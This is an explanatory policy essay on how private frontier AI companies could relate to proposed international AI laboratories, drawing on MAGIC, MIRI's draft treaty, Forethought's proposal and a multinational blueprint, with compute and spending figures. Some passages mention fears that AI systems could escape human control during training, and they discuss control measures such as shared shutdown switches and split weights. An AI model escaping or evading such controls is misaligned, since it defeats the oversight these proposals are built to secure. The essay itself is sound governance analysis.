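# The role of private AI companies in proposed international AI laboratories

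## What is an international AI laboratory, and what could companies do in one?

An international AI laboratory, or joint lab, is a laboratory for AI research or development that several governments sponsor and oversee together. The idea is often called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states jointly fund. Its supporters want public control, or at least public knowledge, of a technology that now comes almost entirely from private firms. The most important of these are the frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the most capable level. They have the staff, computers and experience that an ambitious joint lab would need, so anyone who proposes one has to decide what happens to them. Governments could shut them out, take them over, hire them, buy from them or let them invest.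 Which of these makes sense depends largely on the lab's purpose.

### Four purposes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) separates four objectives that people tend to group under the CERN label. A joint lab could provide compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, to any large research project. It could work on public goods such as clean energy or medical research. It could do safety research, which studies how to understand and control the behaviour of AI systems. Or it could train frontier models itself.

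A lab that only shares out compute threatens no frontier company's business. Companies would meet it mainly as sellers of chips and data-centre space.

A laboratory for safety research would have a more delicate relationship with companies, because its researchers would need models to study. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), co-written by several Google DeepMind employees, outlines an "AI Safety Project" that would obtain models through agreements with leading developers. Companies have reason to refuse full access, since a researcher who has it may be able to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Ho and colleagues point out that some work, such as designing tests for dangerous abilities, needs only an API, a remote connection through which users send requests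 without seeing the model's internal workings. Research on internal mechanisms does need the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. A safety lab could therefore manage with partial access, but it would still depend on the companies' consent or on a law that compels them.

Ho and colleagues describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership for public-interest applications that would buy access from frontier developers or pay them to develop what the market neglects. They compare it to Gavi, the alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. Private firms may serve some languages badly, charge more than poor countries can pay, or withhold the deep access needed for useful local applications. Addressing these gaps would not require the lab to build a rival model. However, Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help much where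 schooling and infrastructure are lacking.

Most of the argument over companies concerns training frontier models, the purpose that puts them in direct competition with states. Sastry and colleagues give several reasons for a public project of this kind. A private firm has a weak claim to make decisions that affect humanity as a whole, and an international body with accountable members has a better one. Securing one project may also cost less than securing many, and member states could halt the work if they became worried. Sastry and colleagues also give reasons against a single project. Several parallel projects might innovate faster and then share what they learn, and an oppressive government could take control of a single one. They also find no widespread agreement on how to govern such a body.

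### What frontier development takes, and who has it

Developing AI requires three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute) and skilled people to combine them. It also requires money, which pays for most of these.

The best figures are for compute, which is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's true figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses.

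OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, as Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* shows. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip.

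The five frontier labs together used about 6.1 million units, roughly a third of the 17.1 million worldwide counted in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the university institute Stanford HAI. Epoch AI also finds a lot of compute that the top labs do not use, although OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their share. A joint lab could in principle rent some of this compute, but the supplier might well be Google, which has its own frontier lab to support.

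Anthropic already relies on other companies for compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's share prospectus that it spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and has future commitments of between $542 billion and $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion. Adding the company's contracts with SpaceX and its new data-centre leases to Forlini's total gives about the same figure. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors, investors and customers. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own needs first. A government that took over Anthropic would therefore acquire large contracts for compute but few data centres.

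Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026), nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). Frontier companies without a rich parent raise capital from investors. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. In November 2026 the company proposed to sell about 801 million more shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which would bring in $56–63 billion before fees.

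These sums reflect the size of the largest training runs, the computations in which a model learns from data. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) projected that a run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The run would draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The projection assumes that models keep improving with scale and that nobody finds a much cheaper method. OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

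Few figures on staff are available. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of the year, less than its compute bill for the second quarter alone. A group of states could employ 5,300 people, but it would be harder to find people who have trained a frontier model, because they work for the companies a joint lab would compete with. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and that Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. A joint lab could therefore recruit elsewhere, though those recruits would have less experience of working at the largest scale.

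Data and algorithmic know-how are the hardest inputs to measure, partly because the companies hide them. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in the AI Index, 87 came from industry and one from a university. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest models. This secrecy seems to give the companies a lead of months rather than years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models have lagged the closed frontier models by about four months since January 2026.

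Governments do have legal power over the inputs. They already use export controls to restrict which countries may buy advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues note that the US Defense Production Act lets the government place orders that manufacturers must fill first. In Belfield's scheme, access to chips is the main inducement for others to take part. A state can therefore have strong leverage over a frontier company without owning any data centres, but only if the company or its suppliers fall under that state's law, which is not the case for most possible members of a joint lab.

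### The roles open to a company

Under exclusion, frontier companies have no part in the joint lab. A mild version lets them compete with it, while a severe version bans frontier work outside the lab. Under absorption, the companies' staff, compute, models or whole businesses move into the lab through recruitment, purchase or compulsion.

A contractor develops systems that the lab commissions and owns, while a supplier provides models, compute or access and keeps its own business separate. Contracts can make the two hard to distinguish, and the best test is who controls the weights at the end. A company that trains a model to the lab's specification, then hands over the weights and the right to alter them, is a contractor. A company that lets the lab use a model it also sells to other customers is a supplier, and it can raise the price or withdraw when the agreement expires.

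A co-investor puts money into the lab in return for profit, rights to results or a say in decisions. A company might well prefer early use of the results to a seat on the board.

Actual proposals combine these roles, and a company's role can change over time. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would begin with a pilot project, expand as the pilot succeeded, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. A company could join as an investor and later be absorbed. Companies could also have roles outside these five. Sastry and colleagues consider sending a joint lab's finished model to licensed bodies in each member country, including private corporations, which would adapt it and offer access. Such a company would be the lab's customer, and the prospect of a licence might reduce its opposition to the lab.

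### Who pays, who works, who votes, who may carry on outside

Because the labels overlap, it helps to ask the same four questions about every design: who pays, who does the work, who votes, and who may keep developing frontier models outside the lab.

Suppose twelve states set up a lab to develop AI for medicine. Together they contribute $5 billion a year, and two companies, A and B, add $500 million each. Company A trains a large general model every year for its own customers and gives the lab a copy, which the lab's 600 researchers adapt to medical work. Each state and each company has one vote on the lab's council, which decides by simple majority. Both companies continue to work on their own models outside the lab.

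Company A is both a supplier and a co-investor here, and nearly all its influence comes from supplying. The lab has never carried out a large training run, so each new generation of its model has to come from A. The states provide five-sixths of the money and cast twelve of the fourteen votes, and the council can outvote A on any subject. But A can respond by declining to renew the agreement, which would leave the lab with last year's model. Company B has paid the same as A and has the same vote, but the lab could lose B without much harm.

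Suppose only the answer about outside work changes, and the twelve states forbid frontier training outside the lab. A can then no longer threaten to leave, unless it can move to a thirteenth country. But A made the yearly model for customers it is no longer allowed to serve, so the council must either commission the training itself, which makes A a contractor, or take over A's people and machines. Either way, the lab has to pay for training that A's customers used to finance, and its $6 billion a year is about what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter of 2026.

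### Where the comparison with CERN fails

CERN is an appealing model for an international AI laboratory because frontier AI has high fixed costs that governments could share. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, governments founded CERN in 1954 to pool money and expertise for physics on a scale that no single country could manage. Its 23 member states fund it. Each has one vote on the council and sends two delegates, one for the government and one for national science.

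However, while firms could sell CERN magnets and cables, none sold discoveries about particles, so none stood to lose customers to CERN. A frontier joint lab would make the same product that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Member states would therefore have reason to quarrel over who may exploit it, and the companies would have reason to object to the lab.

An international AI lab would also have to compete with companies for researchers. Physicists who wanted to work with the largest accelerator had to go to the lab that had it, but AI researchers can choose a company with better equipment than the public lab. Chatham House expects a lab behind the leading edge to find it harder to attract people. Slow committee decisions would also harm an AI lab more than they harmed CERN. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed over a decade to CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron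 Collider. Data centres are built in modules and should go up much faster, but the chips inside them lose value as better ones arrive.

Chatham House suggests that CERN's governance, with its council of member states, could still provide a template for an AI body, arguing that a multinational membership helps insulate the organisation from special interests. Giving each state an equal vote protects small states from large ones, but it is much less clear that it protects the member states from a company that has no vote and knows more than they do. Chatham House expects a safety-minded lab to rely on commercial labs for information about the most capable systems, including design details that those labs would rather keep private. Unless governments make disclosure compulsory, as safety rules do in the aerospace industry, delegates would know only what the companies chose to tell them about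 the systems they were voting on.

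## What would happen if companies were shut out and forbidden to compete?

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest form of exclusion. One international institution would develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the economically valuable work people do. Hausenloy and colleagues fear that such systems could escape human control. They think checks on finished models would come too late, because an AI system might improve rapidly during training.

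### What a company would lose under MAGIC

The ban would apply to large training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest forbidding runs outside the international laboratory that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure a run's size. Member states would order cloud providers to block these runs and would verify each other's compliance. They would also keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states that refused to join.

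This limit is very low by current standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used in December 2025 would reach it in about 14 minutes at the chip efficiency the paper assumes, if a single run could use them all.

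A company could still make narrow systems, such as software that reads medical images or detects fraud. Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC would therefore not affect most AI development. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but being allowed to make narrow systems would help frontier companies little, because they earn their money from general-purpose models. The ban covers training, not sales, so a company could apparently keep selling the general models it already had. However, the proposal also calls for "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else" and gives no rule for existing ones. It offers companies no compensation, and the benefits of MAGIC's work would go to member states.

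Companies would also lose staff. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the best researchers to join MAGIC because nobody else could offer them experiments on that scale. They would sign secrecy agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them. Non-compete clauses would keep them from similar projects after they left, so joining would more or less mean giving up a career in industry.

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and build a treaty on them. They cite as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging CFCs. But unlike CFC manufacturers, which could sell substitutes, frontier AI companies have no obvious substitute for frontier models.

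### The nuclear precedent

The closest historical parallel is the 1946 American plan for the international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that produced it, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power corporation, led its panel of consultants. The panel included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from General Electric, Monsanto and New Jersey Bell Telephone.

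The Acheson-Lilienthal report divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An international authority would control uranium and thorium mines and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Under licence, states and private firms could do the safe work, which included using radioactive isotopes in medicine and research and running reactors on "denatured" fuel, which was meant to be hard to turn into bombs. The panel was too optimistic about denaturing, at least for plutonium, so the line between safe and dangerous work was less reliable than it seemed. MAGIC's line between narrow and advanced AI could similarly shift as training methods improve.

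The panel's case for international ownership also applies to AI. If states could lawfully run dangerous plants, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for, but if only the authority could run them, finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation. Similarly, an inspector enforcing MAGIC would need to show only that a large training run had taken place, not that anyone intended harm.

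Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It kept international ownership or management of dangerous activities but was vaguer about who would own the mines, and it added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted existing weapons destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the negotiations ended without an agreement. The plan failed because the two main powers did not trust each other, and resistance from companies had little to do with it.

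Companies had less to lose from being shut out in 1946 than they would now. The US government had paid for the atomic bomb and owned the plants, while firms such as DuPont built and ran them under contract. There was no private market in plutonium to close down. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a domestic government monopoly and, as Scher and colleagues note, made information about atomic weapons and fissile material secret by default. Congress loosened these rules in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry.

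*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that AI began inside companies, with far less state involvement than nuclear weapons or space exploration had. A government that wanted a monopoly would have to close or take over businesses that already have investors, customers and long contracts for compute. It would therefore face a domestic conflict that Baruch largely avoided, in addition to the distrust between states that defeated his plan.

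### What newer drafts would let companies keep

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft treaty is stricter than MAGIC in that it exempts no joint lab. A globally monitored development project appears only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, perhaps decades later.

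The draft is, however, more specific about existing developers and in some ways more permissive. It too prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of existing models may use up to 10²³ FLOP, and any run above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Companies could keep running and selling their current models. Large data centres could remain privately owned but would be monitored, and the treaty's technical body could permit bigger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues add that if the US government did seize chips, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

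A company in this position would keep its products but lose the means to replace them. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, and auditors might be stationed inside former AI companies to check for it. The company with the best model when the treaty took effect would keep much of its lead, because competitors could not train a better one. But every company would still have to pay for compute it had ordered in the expectation of growth. Some of that compute would serve customers, though much less of it would be useful without new models.

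*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the research group Forethought, includes a plain-English draft treaty that combines a joint lab with a ban on private frontier work. Forethought describes the note as work in progress. Member states would allow training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the lab only with the lab's approval, and only under oversight to ensure that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times MAGIC's. The chips Anthropic had in December 2025 would take about ten days to reach it.

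Forethought's draft also proposes that the lab hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. Companies could buy non-voting shares in the lab. The ban would therefore affect frontier companies very unequally. A company that won a contract would lose its independence but gain a very large customer, while one that did not would depend on income from models below the limit and any dividends from its shares.

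*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, compares a shared laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". It models the running of the shared laboratory on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. It also discusses how to protect proprietary research, prevent leaks and respond if the lab's work reveals a global security threat. The biosafety comparison does not in itself imply a monopoly, since dozens of such laboratories exist under different owners and the rules govern the conditions under which anyone may do the work. The same principle could allow a frontier AI company to continue its work inside an approved facility, and the company would lose much less than it would under MAGIC.

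### Would a monopoly slow the race?

Supporters of a monopoly argue that a developer without competitors can slow down without being overtaken. Scher and colleagues think that the heads of AI companies face a collective action problem, because each may worry about the risks but expects the others to continue. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies say that no company or country can slow down alone, although they ask for tools to control the pace rather than for a pause. Forethought believes that being able to stop for even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI is rapidly improving AI.

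The argument that a single project is easier to secure provides less support for a monopoly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. However, a government could help several companies at once.

A monopoly would end the race only if it covered every country able to compete. Forethought proposes nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and would invite China to join later. It concedes that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If China stayed outside, the lab could not pause for much longer than that without losing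 its lead.

Forethought proposes funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the lab gets far enough ahead to slow down later. Hausenloy and colleagues instead want MAGIC to first build provably safe systems that only match existing ones, then expand their abilities slowly. This is more cautious but depends much more on everyone else stopping. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, suggest that the United States and China jointly back the world's best lab, which would address their rivalry directly and might not require a ban on companies.

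### Is one exempt lab any safer than many?

Scher and colleagues reject a joint development project for now because no one, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe. If they are right about that, the number of labs building it makes little difference.

The strength of this objection depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe through its own carelessness. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and closing four labs lowers it to 10%. But if the 10% is instead the chance that current methods have a fatal flaw that nobody can detect, then either all five labs will fail or none will, and closing four leaves the risk at 10%.

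Hausenloy and colleagues would reply that MAGIC would stop building if it could not prove its systems safe. A monopolist could keep that promise more easily than a company with rivals. But this would work only if the lab could recognise danger in time, and Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A monopoly therefore does a lot to prevent recklessness, but it helps researchers only a little in recognising danger, mainly by giving them more time.

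### Power and innovation

Putting all advanced AI in one institution would also give great power to whoever controlled it. Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection to their own treaty by saying that the present course is worse, since a private company could end up with superintelligence controlled by one to ten people. This is a good defence of a halt, under which nobody builds superintelligence, but it is less convincing for an exempt lab, which would be trying to build very powerful AI and might succeed.

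A joint lab needs other safeguards. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes but require a two-thirds majority for major decisions, such as when to deploy a model. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These measures should make it harder for one government to seize the project. They would do less to protect people in non-member countries or to stop the members from abusing their power together.

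How much innovation would suffer is harder to judge. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than a single centre. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, which would be harder to secure. Supporters of a monopoly can reply that slowing progress is partly the aim, but a monopoly could also slow safety research.

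### Could governments enforce the ban?

Hausenloy and colleagues think enforcement could begin cheaply because cloud providers already track how much computing their customers do. But Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, so if a ban relied on cloud providers, Google would have to police itself. Scher and colleagues would instead put inspectors in data centres and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility.

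Better algorithms are a bigger problem. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which 16 H100s could supply in three days. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, but governments would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate 10,000 chips in one place, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

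This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban some research as well as large training runs. A joint lab would complicate such a ban, because its staff would be doing work forbidden elsewhere. MAGIC might look for ways to get the same abilities from smaller models, and Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if these techniques leaked, they could make the largest existing models much more powerful. The lab could then become the main source of the knowledge others would need to break the ban.

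Companies would also have reason to plan for the ban's end. Finke expects developers with a financial stake to work hard to meet whatever conditions would lift the limits, whether or not the risks had fallen. If the limits had a fixed expiry date, companies could use the time until then to prepare to expand. Finke adds that other actors might try to keep restrictions in place after AI development had become safe. An exempt lab would have a motive to do this, since its monopoly would end with the ban. It would probably also employ many of the experts whom governments would ask whether the ban was still necessary.

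## Can states build a competitive lab without the leading companies?

Most governments could not ban frontier work, because the leading companies are American. A joint lab of other countries would have to compete with those companies without their staff, models or money. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that such a lab could succeed. Its 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and compute that are too small to sustain frontier development alone.

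Abecassis and colleagues argue that if these countries adopt American or Chinese models, they become dependent on a state that could copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off. If they don't, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. The paper doubts that any one country's "national champion" could keep up, so it proposes a partnership that pools compute, researchers and data, and bets on research directions where scale matters less. It was written in November 2025, and there is now another year of evidence on each part of the argument.

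### Compute

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can split the cost of training one that none of them could afford alone.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. They count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the G7 countries other than the United States. These figures are only a rough guide. These counts add up to about 1.4 million, but OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million two months later, so the underlying dataset must have missed most of the world's chips. The dataset also assigns chips to the country that hosts them, so a data centre in Ireland that Microsoft owns would count as European, even though a joint lab could not use it without Microsoft's consent.

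European governments are adding computing capacity. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If each of those chips is worth 2.5 H100s, the five sites together would provide about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic was already using about that much in December 2025. The joint lab would reach the same level roughly two years later, and only if the EU reserved all five sites for it.

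An older estimate has become outdated in much the same way. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki estimated in 2024 that a European lab would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete by 2026. Each superchip contains two AI processors, so this is about a million H100-equivalents on the same assumption. The estimate was about right for the end of 2025, when Meta's frontier lab used that many. But the companies have kept buying chips since then, and nobody has built the European lab.

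### Money

Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of AI chips will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from about $3 billion in 2025, if its cost keeps growing at the historical rate of 1.9 times a year. They use a similar method to project that the cost of the most expensive single training run will rise from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. They call these projections uncertain and note that the figures are not annual budgets, since a leading company may build several clusters in a year. They also report forecasts that go much higher, including Belfield's range of $10–100 billion for a cluster in 2028.

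The higher forecasts now look more plausible. Fitzgerald lists 2026 capital spending plans of $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta.

A public budget of €30–35 billion over three years would be roughly what the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has suggested for a European lab. At $1.15 to the euro, that is $35–40 billion, or $12–13 billion a year. Amazon's capital spending in 2026 is 16 to 19 times the lab's yearly budget. Amazon spends as much as the lab's three-year budget in about two months, and Meta does so in about three.

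This comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) points out that Amazon's total includes robots and satellites. Only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business, which mostly serves other companies. A joint lab would not need to run a cloud business or serve a billion users.

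The public lab's budget is better compared with what a frontier company spends on research and training. Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 works out to about $22 billion a year, including the cost of serving customers. If half of that went to research and training, Anthropic would be spending $11 billion a year on them, close to the lab's whole budget. The lab could then afford something like Anthropic's mid-2026 research programme if it spent almost nothing on staff. But it would be competing with Anthropic in 2028 or 2029, and Anthropic has committed to more than $540 billion of future compute.

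Based on the blueprint's own projection, buying a cluster of leading size in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028 would cost about $37 billion. That would use up the three-year budget before the lab had paid for electricity or researchers.

If investors lost patience with the leading AI companies, the companies' spending could fall quickly, and a public lab with a guaranteed budget might pick up cheap compute and unemployed engineers. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent 121% of its operating cash flow on capital projects in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes. Amazon's free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion. Even so, the companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely.

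Revenue is also growing fast enough to justify some of this spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Companies can spend this revenue on more compute to build better models, which then bring in more revenue. A joint lab that sells little has to ask its member governments for every increase in funding. Rich countries could afford several times €35 billion, but they would have to agree to it repeatedly, each time before seeing results.

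### Researchers

According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues infer that bridge powers could "call home" a large proportion of the leading researchers.

The figure of 87 comes from a list of the 100 most-cited people who used the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, in October 2025. It includes everyone on the list who either had a post outside the United States and China or originally came from outside those two countries. A researcher who left France at 22, has worked in California for 20 years and holds shares in OpenAI is included, and so is a professor in Toronto who has never left. The total therefore combines people who are hard to recruit, like the first, with people who may already be available, like the second.

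The figure of 87 may also overstate the pool because some of these people come from countries that might not join the lab. But the list also misses people. Researchers choose their own labels on Google Scholar, so it omits anyone who uses a different label or has no profile. Citations take years to accumulate and come from published papers, while frontier companies now keep much of their best work secret. An engineer who can keep a training run going across 100,000 chips may have few citations, though such engineers are probably the people a new lab would need most.

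The claim still has some support. Reddel and Pataki cite a finding that 55% of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain, and Britain would be an obvious bridge power. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has also fallen sharply, which should make it easier to keep those who have not yet left. Abecassis and colleagues expect many researchers to prefer a lab with democratic oversight and a commitment to safety, provided it also offers good pay and frontier-scale equipment.

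A public lab could afford to pay competitive salaries. Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were equivalent to roughly $1.2 million per employee a year. At that rate, 1,000 staff would cost $1.2 billion, which is a tenth of the public lab's annual budget and small compared with the cost of chips. Paying a civil servant a million dollars would be politically awkward, however, and the prospect of shares that multiply in value would be harder to match than salaries.

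Hiring experienced people might make the rest of a lab's spending more effective. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant compute and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Reddel and Pataki write that infrastructure in the EU is chronically delivered late, and that a lab would probably have to hire someone from industry who has already built large AI clusters. A lab that excluded companies from membership could therefore still depend on people those companies had trained.

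### Data and research bets

Most training data is public. The expensive data is made to order by experts, such as doctors or programmers who write example answers and grade a model's attempts. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that member states share this cost and contribute datasets that their governments and domestic industries already hold. For example, national health services might have medical records that no company could buy.

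This argument has weakened because companies increasingly learn from their own customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A new lab has no users, so it has no feedback. Governments could partly make up for this by using the lab's models in their own hospitals, schools and tax offices, but officials would first have to accept a model worse than the one they could buy.

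The last part of the plan is to avoid competing on scale. Abecassis and colleagues propose many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs, focused on better algorithms, reasoning and reliability. Members could share pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, and then adapt the resulting model for different uses. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

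A better algorithm usually helps whoever has the most compute. If the lab published a method that halved the cost of training, Google could apply it to far more chips within months. The lab could keep its methods secret, but it would then lose some of the openness that is supposed to attract researchers. Focusing on reliability is more promising, because success would be useful even if Google copied it. Hospitals and banks want models they can trust, and Abecassis and colleagues think companies have not met this demand. The lab's prospects would also improve a lot if scaling stopped working, as Belfield's analysis implies, but there was little sign of this by late 2026.

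### How far behind would the lab be?

The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The strongest developers of these models have mostly worked with less compute than the leading American companies, as a joint lab would.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open model by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon has the largest capital budget in the industry, so money is not the only factor, although much of that budget goes on capacity for other developers.

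Other measures give longer lags. On cyber capabilities, open models trail by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these figures compare open models with the models companies have released, and the companies' internal models are further ahead.

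It is less clear that bridge powers could repeat what Chinese companies have done. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open-weight models, and every model listed for January to August 2026 comes from Moonshot or Zhipu, another Chinese company. The only bridge-power developer on the timeline is Mistral, and both of its entries date from 2023. By the blueprint's figures, China also has about three times as much compute as the G7 without the United States.

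Public bodies in bridge powers have some experience training AI models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, which shows that a public body can carry out the whole process. But the Swiss model is not on Lambert's timeline, and training a model that competes with the best is much harder.

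A joint lab with a budget of this size and good leadership could plausibly get within about a year of the frontier, though not immediately. Matching the frontier would probably take several times the money and many people from the leading companies.

### Faster research inside the companies

A one-year lag matters more if the leaders are speeding up, and at least one of them is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and METR attributes perhaps 80% of it to help from AI itself (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

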